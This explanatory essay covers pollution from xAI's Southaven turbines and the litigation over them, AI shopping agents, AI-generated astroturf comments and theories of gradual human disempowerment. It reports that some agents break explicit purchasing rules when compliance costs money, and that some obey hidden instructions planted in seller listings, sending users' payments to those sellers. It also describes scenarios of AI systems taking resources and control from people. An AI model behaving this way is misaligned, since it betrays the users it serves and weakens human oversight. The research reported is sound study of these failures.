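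On 30 July the state agreed to a timetable for removing the turbines, with the newest allowed to stay until July 2027. It let most of those with SCR stay beyond their first year, partly because they were cleaner. But these had mostly arrived early, so they must be removed by the end of 2026, before many of the dirtier ones.

### What reached the neighbours

Qiang and colleagues used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide over Southaven. They compared levels within 5 kilometres of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometres away, then compared that gap with the gap on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the gap grew by about half the earlier average level near the site. It was the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020.

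There is strong evidence that xAI's turbines caused the increase in pollution. The pollution grew as xAI added turbines. It spread downwind and built up when the wind was weak. Two nearby gas power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase.

About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. About 76 percent of them are Black, and 27 percent live below the poverty line, compared with 10 percent in the Mississippi county where the turbines are. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, so they breathe the exhaust but get none of Southaven's new tax revenue.

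They also had no official way to know how bad the air was. The nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide was 25 kilometres away. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, put up three monitors of her own, which recorded fine particles above EPA's daily standard about a third of the time but could not show how much came from the turbines.

Nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles over several hours, often far from where they were emitted. Qiang and colleagues use models to estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a loss of about $49 million, with more than 80 percent of the deaths outside Mississippi. Using a more recent study of how particles affect death rates would raise the estimate to about 8.5 deaths. Neither figure includes asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide, harm from ozone, or the particles that turbines emit directly.

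If sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are also counted, the turbines do about as much harm per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine, they would do less harm. The missing controls and the choice of a site between two neighbourhoods are therefore stronger grounds for criticising xAI than its use of gas.

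Residents complain at least as much about noise. An acoustics firm found that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb. Logsdon's husband earns $21 an hour, their mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doubts they could afford to move. She and other residents are suing over lost sleep and falling property values. Noise does have a market price if it lowers house values, but homeowners bear that loss unless a court makes the company pay.

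### Cheap controls and expensive time

xAI could easily have afforded to do less harm. In May, SpaceX disclosed that another AI developer, Anthropic, would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power at the two Colossus sites, or about $41 million a day. One customer's payments for two days would more than cover the estimated yearly health damage.

SCR would cost even less than the damage if operators installed it on new turbines. Qiang and colleagues estimate that SCR used for 30 years costs $13,100 to $14,300 per tonne of nitrogen oxides removed. At that price, removing 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides from the uncontrolled turbines would cost roughly $23 million a year. Adding SCR to a turbine that is about to be removed costs far more per tonne.

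Data-centre developers were short of time. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so opening a large one a few months early is worth billions. But developers could start quickly and still use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions, since seven of the first eight turbines at Southaven had it.

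The rules gave the owners little reason to fit it to the rest. The owner pays for the equipment once, while the health benefits build up year by year:

| Benefits counted for SCR on a new turbine | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| One year, all states | $0.18 |
| Two years, all states | $0.33 to $0.34 |
| 30 years, all states | $1.49 to $1.62 |
| 30 years, Mississippi only | $0.27 to $0.29 |

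A regulator who considers only one short stay, or only Mississippi residents, would conclude that SCR is not worth the money. But a turbine can run for decades, moving from site to site, so each regulator could reach the same conclusion and none would require the controls. Qiang and colleagues propose standards that continue to apply to a turbine when it moves. EPA's turbine rule of January 2026 instead set looser limits for turbines that stay in one place for up to two years.

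Buyers and investors did not supply the missing pressure. SpaceX disclosed the Anthropic contract a month after the dispute reached federal court, and in June it raised $75 billion from new shareholders. Chatbot users can't tell whether the turbine that powered an answer had SCR.

xAI's handling of water shows the same preference for speed. It promised Memphis a plant that would let the company use recycled water, but the city never got a binding agreement, and construction stopped partway through. A local water group says finishing the plant would cost another $100 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's payments. The head of the city's utility told the council that work could restart in early 2027.

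### The lawsuit

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI on 14 April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens take polluters to court.

In a county that meets federal air standards, a new plant able to emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year must get a permit first and use the best available pollution controls. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) says the first 27 turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year if they ran at full capacity. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the larger fleet running in spring and summer 2026 actually emitted nitrogen oxides at a rate of about 1,900 tonnes a year.

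xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt. The NAACP replied that under federal rules a turbine on a trailer is still stationary unless it moves while it works. The company also argued that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, so that citizen suits are unconstitutional, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

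In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and in July it added that EPA's administrator agreed (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). The court refused on 19 October. Four days later the department asked for a declaration that the suit could not continue against the government's wishes. It argued that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security because the military relies on Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). If courts let the government end such suits, neighbours could enforce the Clean Air Act only when the government of the day did not object.

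On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources and that citizens may sue. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI otherwise, but she wrote that its opinion did not bind the court. Her ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

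By then the first turbines had been at Southaven for more than a year. The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, or slightly more than one day of Anthropic's payments. Several violations would cost more, but an order to stop the turbines would put far more pressure on the company than a fine.

### Towns vote

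Elsewhere, residents have tried to stop data centres before anyone builds them. By 4 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, most of them at the midterm elections the day before. They chose tighter controls in 46, according to Ballotpedia figures reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that about 77 percent of voters voted against data centres and that citizens had started more than half of the measures.

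Some of these measures ban data centres, while others pause them, limit their energy use or require a public vote on each project. Whalen (2026) explains in *Voters across the country reject data centers* that a few only advise local officials. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the result of 46 out of 47 is weaker evidence about the whole country than it seems. But the opposition is broad. In a poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, only 11 percent of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their own community.

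City councils have been more divided:

- Boise, Idaho, paused very large data centres on 10 November. It had no applications for one, so the pause cost it nothing yet.
- Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until the end of June 2027.
- Aurora, Colorado, rejected a pause in late October while residents called out "shame", according to Harford (2026), in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of ‘shame’*.
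- Memphis split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, which therefore failed, and then passed one of 135 days by 7–5. Two weeks earlier a meeting on the subject had led to a fist fight at City Hall, according to Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*.

Councillors have a budget to balance, which may explain some of the difference. Memphis has decided to spend a quarter of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, mostly on projects in the surrounding neighbourhoods. This partly compensates residents but does not make the air cleaner.

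At least 15 states have considered restrictions on new data centres, and about half of the proposals have failed. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York became the first state to impose a pause, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped a set of state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying the effects of data centres, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

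### Is this an income effect?

Rising income can't explain why the opposition appeared so suddenly. At the survey elasticity of 0.59, income growth of 4 percent over two years would raise willingness to pay for clean air or quiet by only about 2.4 percent. The bigger change was in the number and size of the projects. Americans may already have valued quiet and clean air highly, partly because they are rich, but had little reason to show it until someone proposed a power plant nearby.

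Vote totals alone can't show whether richer towns object more. That would take a comparison like the one Kahn and Matsusaka made for California, with income, education and local jobs all included. The places in the news vary widely in income. Edmond is one of Oklahoma's richer cities, while Marshalltown, Iowa, which adopted a four-month pause in August, is a meatpacking town. Many of the opponents in Southaven and South Memphis have low incomes. When nearly every town votes the same way, income cannot explain much about which side wins, though it may still affect the margin or whether a town can afford a good lawyer.

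Electricity bills also make the votes harder to interpret. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Electricity has a price, so a vote against higher bills is not evidence of demand for an unpriced good. Bills take a larger share of a poor household's income, so opposition based on bills could be strongest in poor towns, the reverse of what the income effect predicts. Activists also mention pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and some people may simply have been voting against AI. A yes-or-no vote does not separate these motives.

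The distinction matters because a policy can resolve one complaint and worsen another. In March the White House asked AI companies to sign a voluntary pledge to "build, bring, or buy" their own power, so that other customers' bills would not rise, and xAI signed. A company that keeps the pledge by running turbines on site protects distant customers from higher bills but exposes its neighbours to the exhaust.

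### Where the projects go

The Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American that dozens of turbines disappeared from Colossus 1 around the time similar ones appeared in Mississippi. Residents in Tennessee had won strict limits in the company's permit there, and the company put its next turbines a few miles away in Mississippi, where the regulator did not ask for a permit. KeShaun Pearson, who leads a Memphis campaign against pollution, says companies treat communities like his as "the path of least resistance".

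That is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't prove xAI chose these places because residents were poor or Black. The company wanted an empty factory with heavy power lines, and such factories are often in old industrial districts where homes are cheap. Mahoney writes that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. As with the smelters in Khanna and Plassmann's data, that pattern could come from companies avoiding residents who can oppose them effectively, from cheap land, or from decisions planners made generations ago.

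A local ban can also move pollution without reducing it. As of May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*. If they build in another state instead, New Yorkers will have cleaner air, but people near the new sites will be exposed to pollution from the turbines. The turbines are also easy to move. South Australia bought nine as an emergency power plant in 2017, and by 2022 they were operating at two other power stations under 25-year leases. If most towns refuse data centres, developers may have to offer quieter and cleaner projects to win approval anywhere, or they may concentrate on the towns that most need the tax revenue.

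### People on both sides

This conflict is among people. Shareholders own SpaceX, officials granted the permits and voters passed the bans. The AI systems inside Colossus own nothing and did not choose the site. People also filled the hearing in Southaven, although software can now write thousands of public comments. The case is therefore direct evidence about what happens when some people want AI quickly and others want quiet and clean air, but only indirect evidence about an economy in which AI systems spend money on their own ends.

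The neighbours in Southaven at least had an identifiable company to sue and a judge who could order it to stop. Their opponents also appealed to human interests. Mississippi's governor wrote to the court about the state's economy, and the Justice Department based its argument on what American commanders want from Grok.

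## AI agents that shop and speak for people

The people who objected to xAI's turbines went to the hearings themselves. Software can now do much of the shopping, bargaining and letter-writing that people use to show what they want. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. When an AI agent makes the purchase or writes the letter, it also has to convey the person's wish for clean air or safety to the producer or regulator.

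### When agents' mistakes distort prices

Agents should improve markets by comparing far more offers than a person has time for. But nobody can tell an agent every preference they have, so it will sometimes choose what its user would not have chosen. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these mistakes leave the user with a worse set of goods and may stop prices from reflecting what people want. The price problem goes away if each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

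Suppose tenants would each pay an extra $100 a month to live away from a motorway. If half of their AI agents overestimate that amount by $30 and the other half underestimate it by $30, the difference in rent can stay near $100. If every agent ignores the fumes, the difference disappears. Developers then have no reason to build away from the road, and an economist who studied the rents would conclude that tenants didn't mind the fumes.

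A few companies' models may end up serving millions of users, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

### What shopping agents respond to

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what drives agents' choices. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick one for a user with no stated requirements. The products ranged from toothpaste to washing machines. For each kind of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying position, price, ratings, number of reviews and badges.

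They then fitted a model in which each product gets a score, and a higher score makes the agent more likely to choose it:

score = β·(top row) + α·ln(price) + other factors

The table shows what their estimates imply for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
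| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price 10 percent lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The agents reacted to price sensibly and about as strongly as human shoppers, but their reactions to position are harder to defend. Because α is negative, the price would have to rise by a factor of e^(−β/α) to cancel out the advantage of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 this factor is about 2.1, so it would choose a $20 lamp in the bottom row about as often as the same lamp for $42 in the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

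Ito and Zhang used the same kind of ratio to estimate what Chinese households would pay for cleaner air. If AI agents had bought those purifiers, the ratio would partly have measured the habits of a language model. Those habits can also change suddenly when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, even though what users wanted hadn't changed.

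Sellers can exploit these habits without lowering a price or improving a product. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. The rewrite had no clear effect in three quarters of the tests. On average it raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the largest increase was 23.6 points.

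Human shoppers are influenced by position and badges too, so a biased agent could still do better than its user. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same pairs of products. A higher rating made most of the models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for the people. Eight of the models also reacted more strongly than the people to lines such as "This product is a best seller!" The human figures are rough because only 30 people took part, but the gap in reactions to ratings is too large for the small sample to explain.

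Cherep and colleagues also gave some agents a short description of the user. When it mentioned a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price and gave ratings much less weight. This matters for unpriced goods because people usually tell an agent what they can afford but rarely mention the fumes they would like to avoid.

### First offers and false claims

In many purchases the seller may have an agent too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation built mainly at Microsoft, had agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth

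utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order included everything the customer had asked for and 0 otherwise. If a meal is worth $40 to a customer and costs $20, the customer gains $20 from the right restaurant and loses $20 at one without the outdoor seating.

When the agents saw only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

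Bansal and colleagues think one reason is that agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. Models took the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever took the third. This doesn't hurt the customer if all the offers are equally good, but if some are better than others, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from cooking better food.

Some restaurants also made false claims, such as having organic ingredients or a top rating from the health department. Others hid text in their descriptions that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The false credentials won extra business from two smaller models, and the hidden instructions often drew all of the payments from those two models and GPT-4o. False credentials are a particular problem for goods like food safety, which neither the customer nor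 the agent can check from the menu.

The models in these experiments are at least a year old, and newer ones make fewer outright mistakes. Allouah and colleagues found that newer releases more often chose the cheapest of several identical products. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a bargaining experiment, found that the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in about a fifth of cases and the strongest group never did. But these experiments test whether an agent can pursue a goal it has been given. Even the Microsoft simulation counted outdoor seating only if the customer had asked for it, and a more capable agent may still ignore anything its user doesn't mention.

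### Wishes the user never mentioned

Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested this with animal welfare as the attribute the user leaves out. In one of their 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent chooses from seven activities, two of which involve fighting bulls. Across all scenarios, an agent that picked at random would avoid harming animals 65 percent of the time.

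None of the ten models did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.7 percent, and the others scored between 19 and 40 percent. GPT-5.5, one of the newer models tested, was among the two lowest, so greater capability did not solve the problem.

The comparison with chance makes the agents look worse than they are. Brazilek and colleagues wrote the harmful option to match the request most closely, so an agent that only tried to give users what they asked for would score below the 65 percent expected by chance. Some users might also have booked the harmful option, such as a bullfight, themselves.

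A second version of the test kept the same requests and activities but changed the agent's instructions to describe a travel company that favours experiences good for people, animals and places. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The average rise, 48 points, was about as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the first version. Part of the gain may just show that models follow instructions, but most of them could evidently recognise the harm and had not taken it into account when nobody mentioned it.

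The company that runs the agent writes those instructions, so it can strongly influence which unmentioned wishes the agent considers. A travel site that earns commission on bullfight tickets has little reason to add the line about animals.

Across the 13 scenarios, the agents also did better where an activity's effects on animals had received more attention in news, web searches and Wikipedia. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. Thirteen scenarios is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, agents will help least with dangers that few people have written about, such as a new chemical in a workplace.

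AI agents can break even an explicit rule when following it costs money. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave purchasing agents an environmental rule that required them to use certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. Across a range of wordings and pressures, the worst of twelve models complied 43.5 percent of the time and the best 89.5 percent. Mentioning a small fine could make an agent less likely to comply, because the agent then weighed the fine against the savings.

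A model's stated views on the environment are probably a poor guide to what it will buy. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that language models express greener attitudes than the average German survey respondent. Californians who voted against caged eggs and kept buying them had a good reason for the mismatch, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that books a bullfight.

### Better agents for people who can pay

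In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade real goods for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). The employees told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, and their agents then bargained without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, though staff at an AI company may be keener on it than most people.

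In parallel trials, some people's agents ran on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others' on a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents on the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. People with the weaker agents got worse deals but rated them just as fair.

If better agents cost more, income will affect what people get in two ways. A richer tenant will be willing to pay more for a quiet flat and will also have an agent that negotiates a lower rent for it. A poorer tenant may not realise that a better deal was possible.

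Hadfield and Koh point out that you can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. A worker could have an agent that turns down dangerous jobs. But the worker still needs wages by the end of the month, and an employer that knows this can wait. If both sides choose agents that hold out for better terms, they may also miss deals that would have helped them both.

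### How agents could strengthen demand

A person looking for a flat might view five and never think to check the air at each. An agent could check 500 addresses against pollution readings, noise maps and crash records at almost no cost. Chinese households bought far more purifiers once they could see pollution readings, so people may act on such information. Agents could provide this information for every purchase, but only where somebody has measured the pollution. The neighbours of xAI's turbines, for example, had no official monitor nearby.

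The best evidence for this hopeful view comes from studies of hidden fees, which buyers often overlook, as they do unpriced goods. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, cite a field trial in which a shopping tool that showed the full price removed most of the overcharge for its users. They also simulate a car rental market in which language models act as the customers, assistants and sellers. One fee was for an add-on that customers had to cancel before a deadline. Without an assistant, customers cancelled in time on 36 percent of rentals. This rose to 97 percent with an assistant that had permission to cancel and to 93 percent with one that could only give advice.

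The assistants cut their users' spending by $13.70 a day when sellers could not react. Sellers then raised their daily rates and lowered their fees, which reduced the saving to $8.70. Spending by customers without assistants rose by only $0.40, too little to distinguish from zero. Sellers could defend themselves better by allowing cancellation only by phone, which cut the success rate of customers with assistants to 13 percent.

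These simulated customers read the fine print on more than 80 percent of days, which hardly any real customer does, so the results are better evidence of how sellers might respond than of how much real people would save.

Agents could also help people discover what they care about. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), 25 people imagined buying a sweater. When they didn't understand a feature well enough to have a preference and asked for an explanation, they could usually state a preference afterwards. In the clothing part of a larger test with simulated shoppers, such features included being "sustainable", "vegan" or certified free of toxins.

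Agents rarely gave the simulated shoppers that kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94 percent of the time when it knew all the shopper's preferences from the start. When it had five turns of conversation to learn them, the shopper ended up with the right product only 28 percent of the time. No model did better than 56 percent in these conversations.

Some developers want to go further and promote green products. *LLMGreenRec* (2026) describes a shopping recommender designed to do this. But there is still little evidence that such systems change what people buy, according to *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026). A recommender that pushes green products on people who don't want them would also distort demand, though environmentalists would like the result.

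### Twenty thousand comments against a clean-air rule

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance and set targets for selling electric ones. The agency expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

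It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas an agenda item usually attracts a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times later found, through public records requests, that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign but did not say who paid for it.

The agency contacted a small sample of the senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. At least a few of the emails were probably not genuine, but we can't infer much about the rest from five replies. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent.

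The headline of the reprint, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, goes further than the article, which says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments were opposed, and many speakers at the meeting worried about the cost of new appliances.

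In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate an alleged AI astroturf campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The company involved faces similar allegations in North Carolina, where officials said residents had denied sending messages about gas projects, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general LA district attorney to investigate AI* (2026).

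Comments that take little effort to write are a problem even when every sender is real. When a letter takes an hour to write, an official can infer that the sender cares enough to give up an hour. If software cuts the time to ten seconds, 20,000 letters take about as much time as 56 did before. An official who goes by the number of letters will overestimate how strongly people feel, and one who has learned to ignore mass emails may also ignore residents who mean what they write.

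AI agents could weaken the kind of public pressure that worked in China, where regulators became much more likely to inspect a factory when a complaint had a few extra likes and shares. Once software can produce complaints and likes by the thousand, regulators can no longer take them as evidence that the public is watching. A local referendum on a data centre avoids this problem because each voter counts once. An agency could also avoid it by surveying a random sample of residents.

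Governments have also begun to use AI to review rules. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency built a tool to pick out federal regulations that no statute requires, so that agencies could repeal them. That task does not require assessing how much people value what a regulation protects, unless officials add that requirement.

### Help for people with little time

The same technology could help people who have never taken part in a rule-making. A permit application can run to hundreds of pages, and the deadline for comments may pass before most neighbours hear of it. An AI assistant could explain what a plant would emit, draft a comment from what a resident tells it, find other worried residents, and point out that the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue. This would help most in places like South Memphis, where many people can't afford a lawyer or a day off work.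 It would also reduce the advantage of companies that can pay consultants to write for them.

The simulation of car renters suggests that such help should include more than information. Most of the renters read the terms but still missed the deadline, and they did much better once an assistant gave them a definite plan. A resident may likewise know about a hearing and dislike the project but never get around to writing.

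But Mississippi's permit board approved xAI's plant even though every speaker at the hearing opposed it. A few hundred more well-written comments would probably not have changed that vote. Helping opponents sue sooner might have achieved more, because a court can order a company to stop.

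## Economies in which AI systems earn and spend

Shopping and bargaining agents spend their users' money. If an agent ignores motorway fumes, its user still has an income and can switch to a better agent. Autonomous AI systems might instead earn money and spend it on their own goals. Firms could then profit without serving people at all, and economic growth might no longer enable people to pay more for clean air or quiet.

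### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people, without anyone having to plan it, because it depends on their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60 percent for over a century. People do most of the work and so receive most of the income, and firms compete for that income by making what people want. If AI replaces most human labour, people lose their wages and can keep spending only if they get money some other way.

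Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to make this switch even if nobody wants the overall result. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose business to faster rivals. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but they have few such obligations for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

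In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. GDP could boom while most of the output went into computing centres doing calculations of no use to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Entertainment might still be cheap, since it would need little besides computing power.

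The human share of spending is close to 100 percent today, so the 70 and 60 percent figures don't measure it. Most of the rest of GDP is investment and government spending, which people direct as owners and voters. The economist Anton Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divided American spending in 2018 into 68 percent for humans, 18 percent for machines and 17 percent shared through government. (The total exceeds 100 because the country imports more than it exports.) But the 18 percent is total investment, which includes equipment used to serve people, such as a bakery's new oven. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to measure how much AI systems spend without supervision.

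### If people own the machines

Wages can disappear without the human share of spending falling, because people also receive rents, dividends and profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will be capital income and go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, developers could keep making copies until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the machines. Competition doesn't force people to give up ownership, since an investor can let an AI system run a company unsupervised and still keep the shares.

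This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose influence, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about how AI systems would come to own things. But the reply assumes that the law keeps property under human ownership and that owners can control what their systems do with it. Korinek (2018) points out in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* that shareholders in large technology companies already have little control over those companies.

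The reply also allows for a very small number of owners, which the critique describes as a serious danger. Concentrated ownership could weaken demand for unpriced goods even if the human share stayed at 100 percent. Suppose 100 people with equal incomes would each pay $100 a year for cleaner air, or $10,000 together, and output then grows tenfold. With an income elasticity of 0.6, they would together pay about $39,800 if everyone shared the gain equally. If one owner got the whole gain, the total would be only about $15,800, and the owner could move somewhere cleaner. Nobody has measured the elasticity for someone whose income grows 900-fold, but with any elasticity below one, the total would be lower if one owner got the whole gain.

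### An economy without people

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek's model treats them alike, since both supply labour and use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", Korinek says in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, but the economic function is the same.

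In the simplest version,

output = T^α·(A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α)

T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are how much work each human and each machine can do, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Humans and machines each need a certain amount of output to replace themselves, so their numbers settle where total output just covers both groups' upkeep.

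For example, suppose α is one half, a machine does four times as much work as a person, and each needs one unit of output a year. Without machines, the land can support a million people.

| Steady state | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1.00 million | 0 | 1 million |
| As many people as possible | 1.33 million | 0.67 million | 2 million |
| No people | 0 | 4 million | 4 million |

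In the second row, machines help people. The last machine added produces just enough to cover its own upkeep, and the earlier ones raised output by more than they use. But a person's wage is only 0.25 units, a quarter of what they need to live. The other 0.75 comes from rent on the land. If people lost the land, they could not survive on their wages, even though the economy would produce twice as much as it did before machines.

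In the third row, machines produce only for other machines, and output is higher still. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes this as an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" and notes that the machines need not be conscious. An economy's position between the extremes depends on who controls the fixed resources. AI systems could acquire these resources legally, by earning more than people or saving more patiently, or illegally, as a computer virus does when it takes over computing power.

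If machines keep improving, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero in the long run, with three exceptions. Humans survive if they keep all the property, if AI systems have no use for the fixed resources that human goods require, or if AI systems need something that only human labour can make.

The model proves that such an economy is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely. It also assumes that the human population rises and falls with the food supply, which is a poor description of rich countries, where birth rates fell as incomes rose. The wage result is harder to dismiss because it depends only on a scarce resource and machines that can do the same work as people.

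### Would output collapse without human buyers?

A common objection is that companies need customers, so an economy that impoverished people would ruin itself. Alex Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten of each a day and no more. If machines replace all the workers, the owners buy only 200 items a day, although the machines could supply 10,000.

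Imas then puts numbers on a similar case:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Before automation, workers get 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Together they spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. After automation, workers get only 5 percent of income, so average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending to 40, but output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

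Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely. It requires owners who can't think of anything new to buy, savings that don't turn into investment, and a government that does nothing. When Imas adds investment to the model, firms have to invest more than half of output to keep output at 100. That would be hard, but perhaps possible if AI created enough new things to build.

In other models, output falls for different reasons. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) studies an economy where one firm is the only seller and the only employer, and finds that automation can make the firm produce less. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, by Sachs and Benzell, finds that better robots raise output for a while but can later lower wages and consumption. In a related model that Imas describes, young workers earn less and so save less, which leaves the next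 generation with less capital. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

None of this guarantees that the economy will keep serving people. The objection assumes that only humans buy things, which Korinek calls a fallacy. Suppose the 95 percent of income that Imas assigns to owners went instead to AI systems that spent 90 cents of each extra dollar on chips and power. The same formula would then put demand at 400, and the machines' capacity would limit output. Even if AI systems bought nothing, firms would have trouble preventing a collapse. A company that kept paying its workers so they could shop would bear the whole cost, while other companies made most of the sales.

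### Would people still find paid work?

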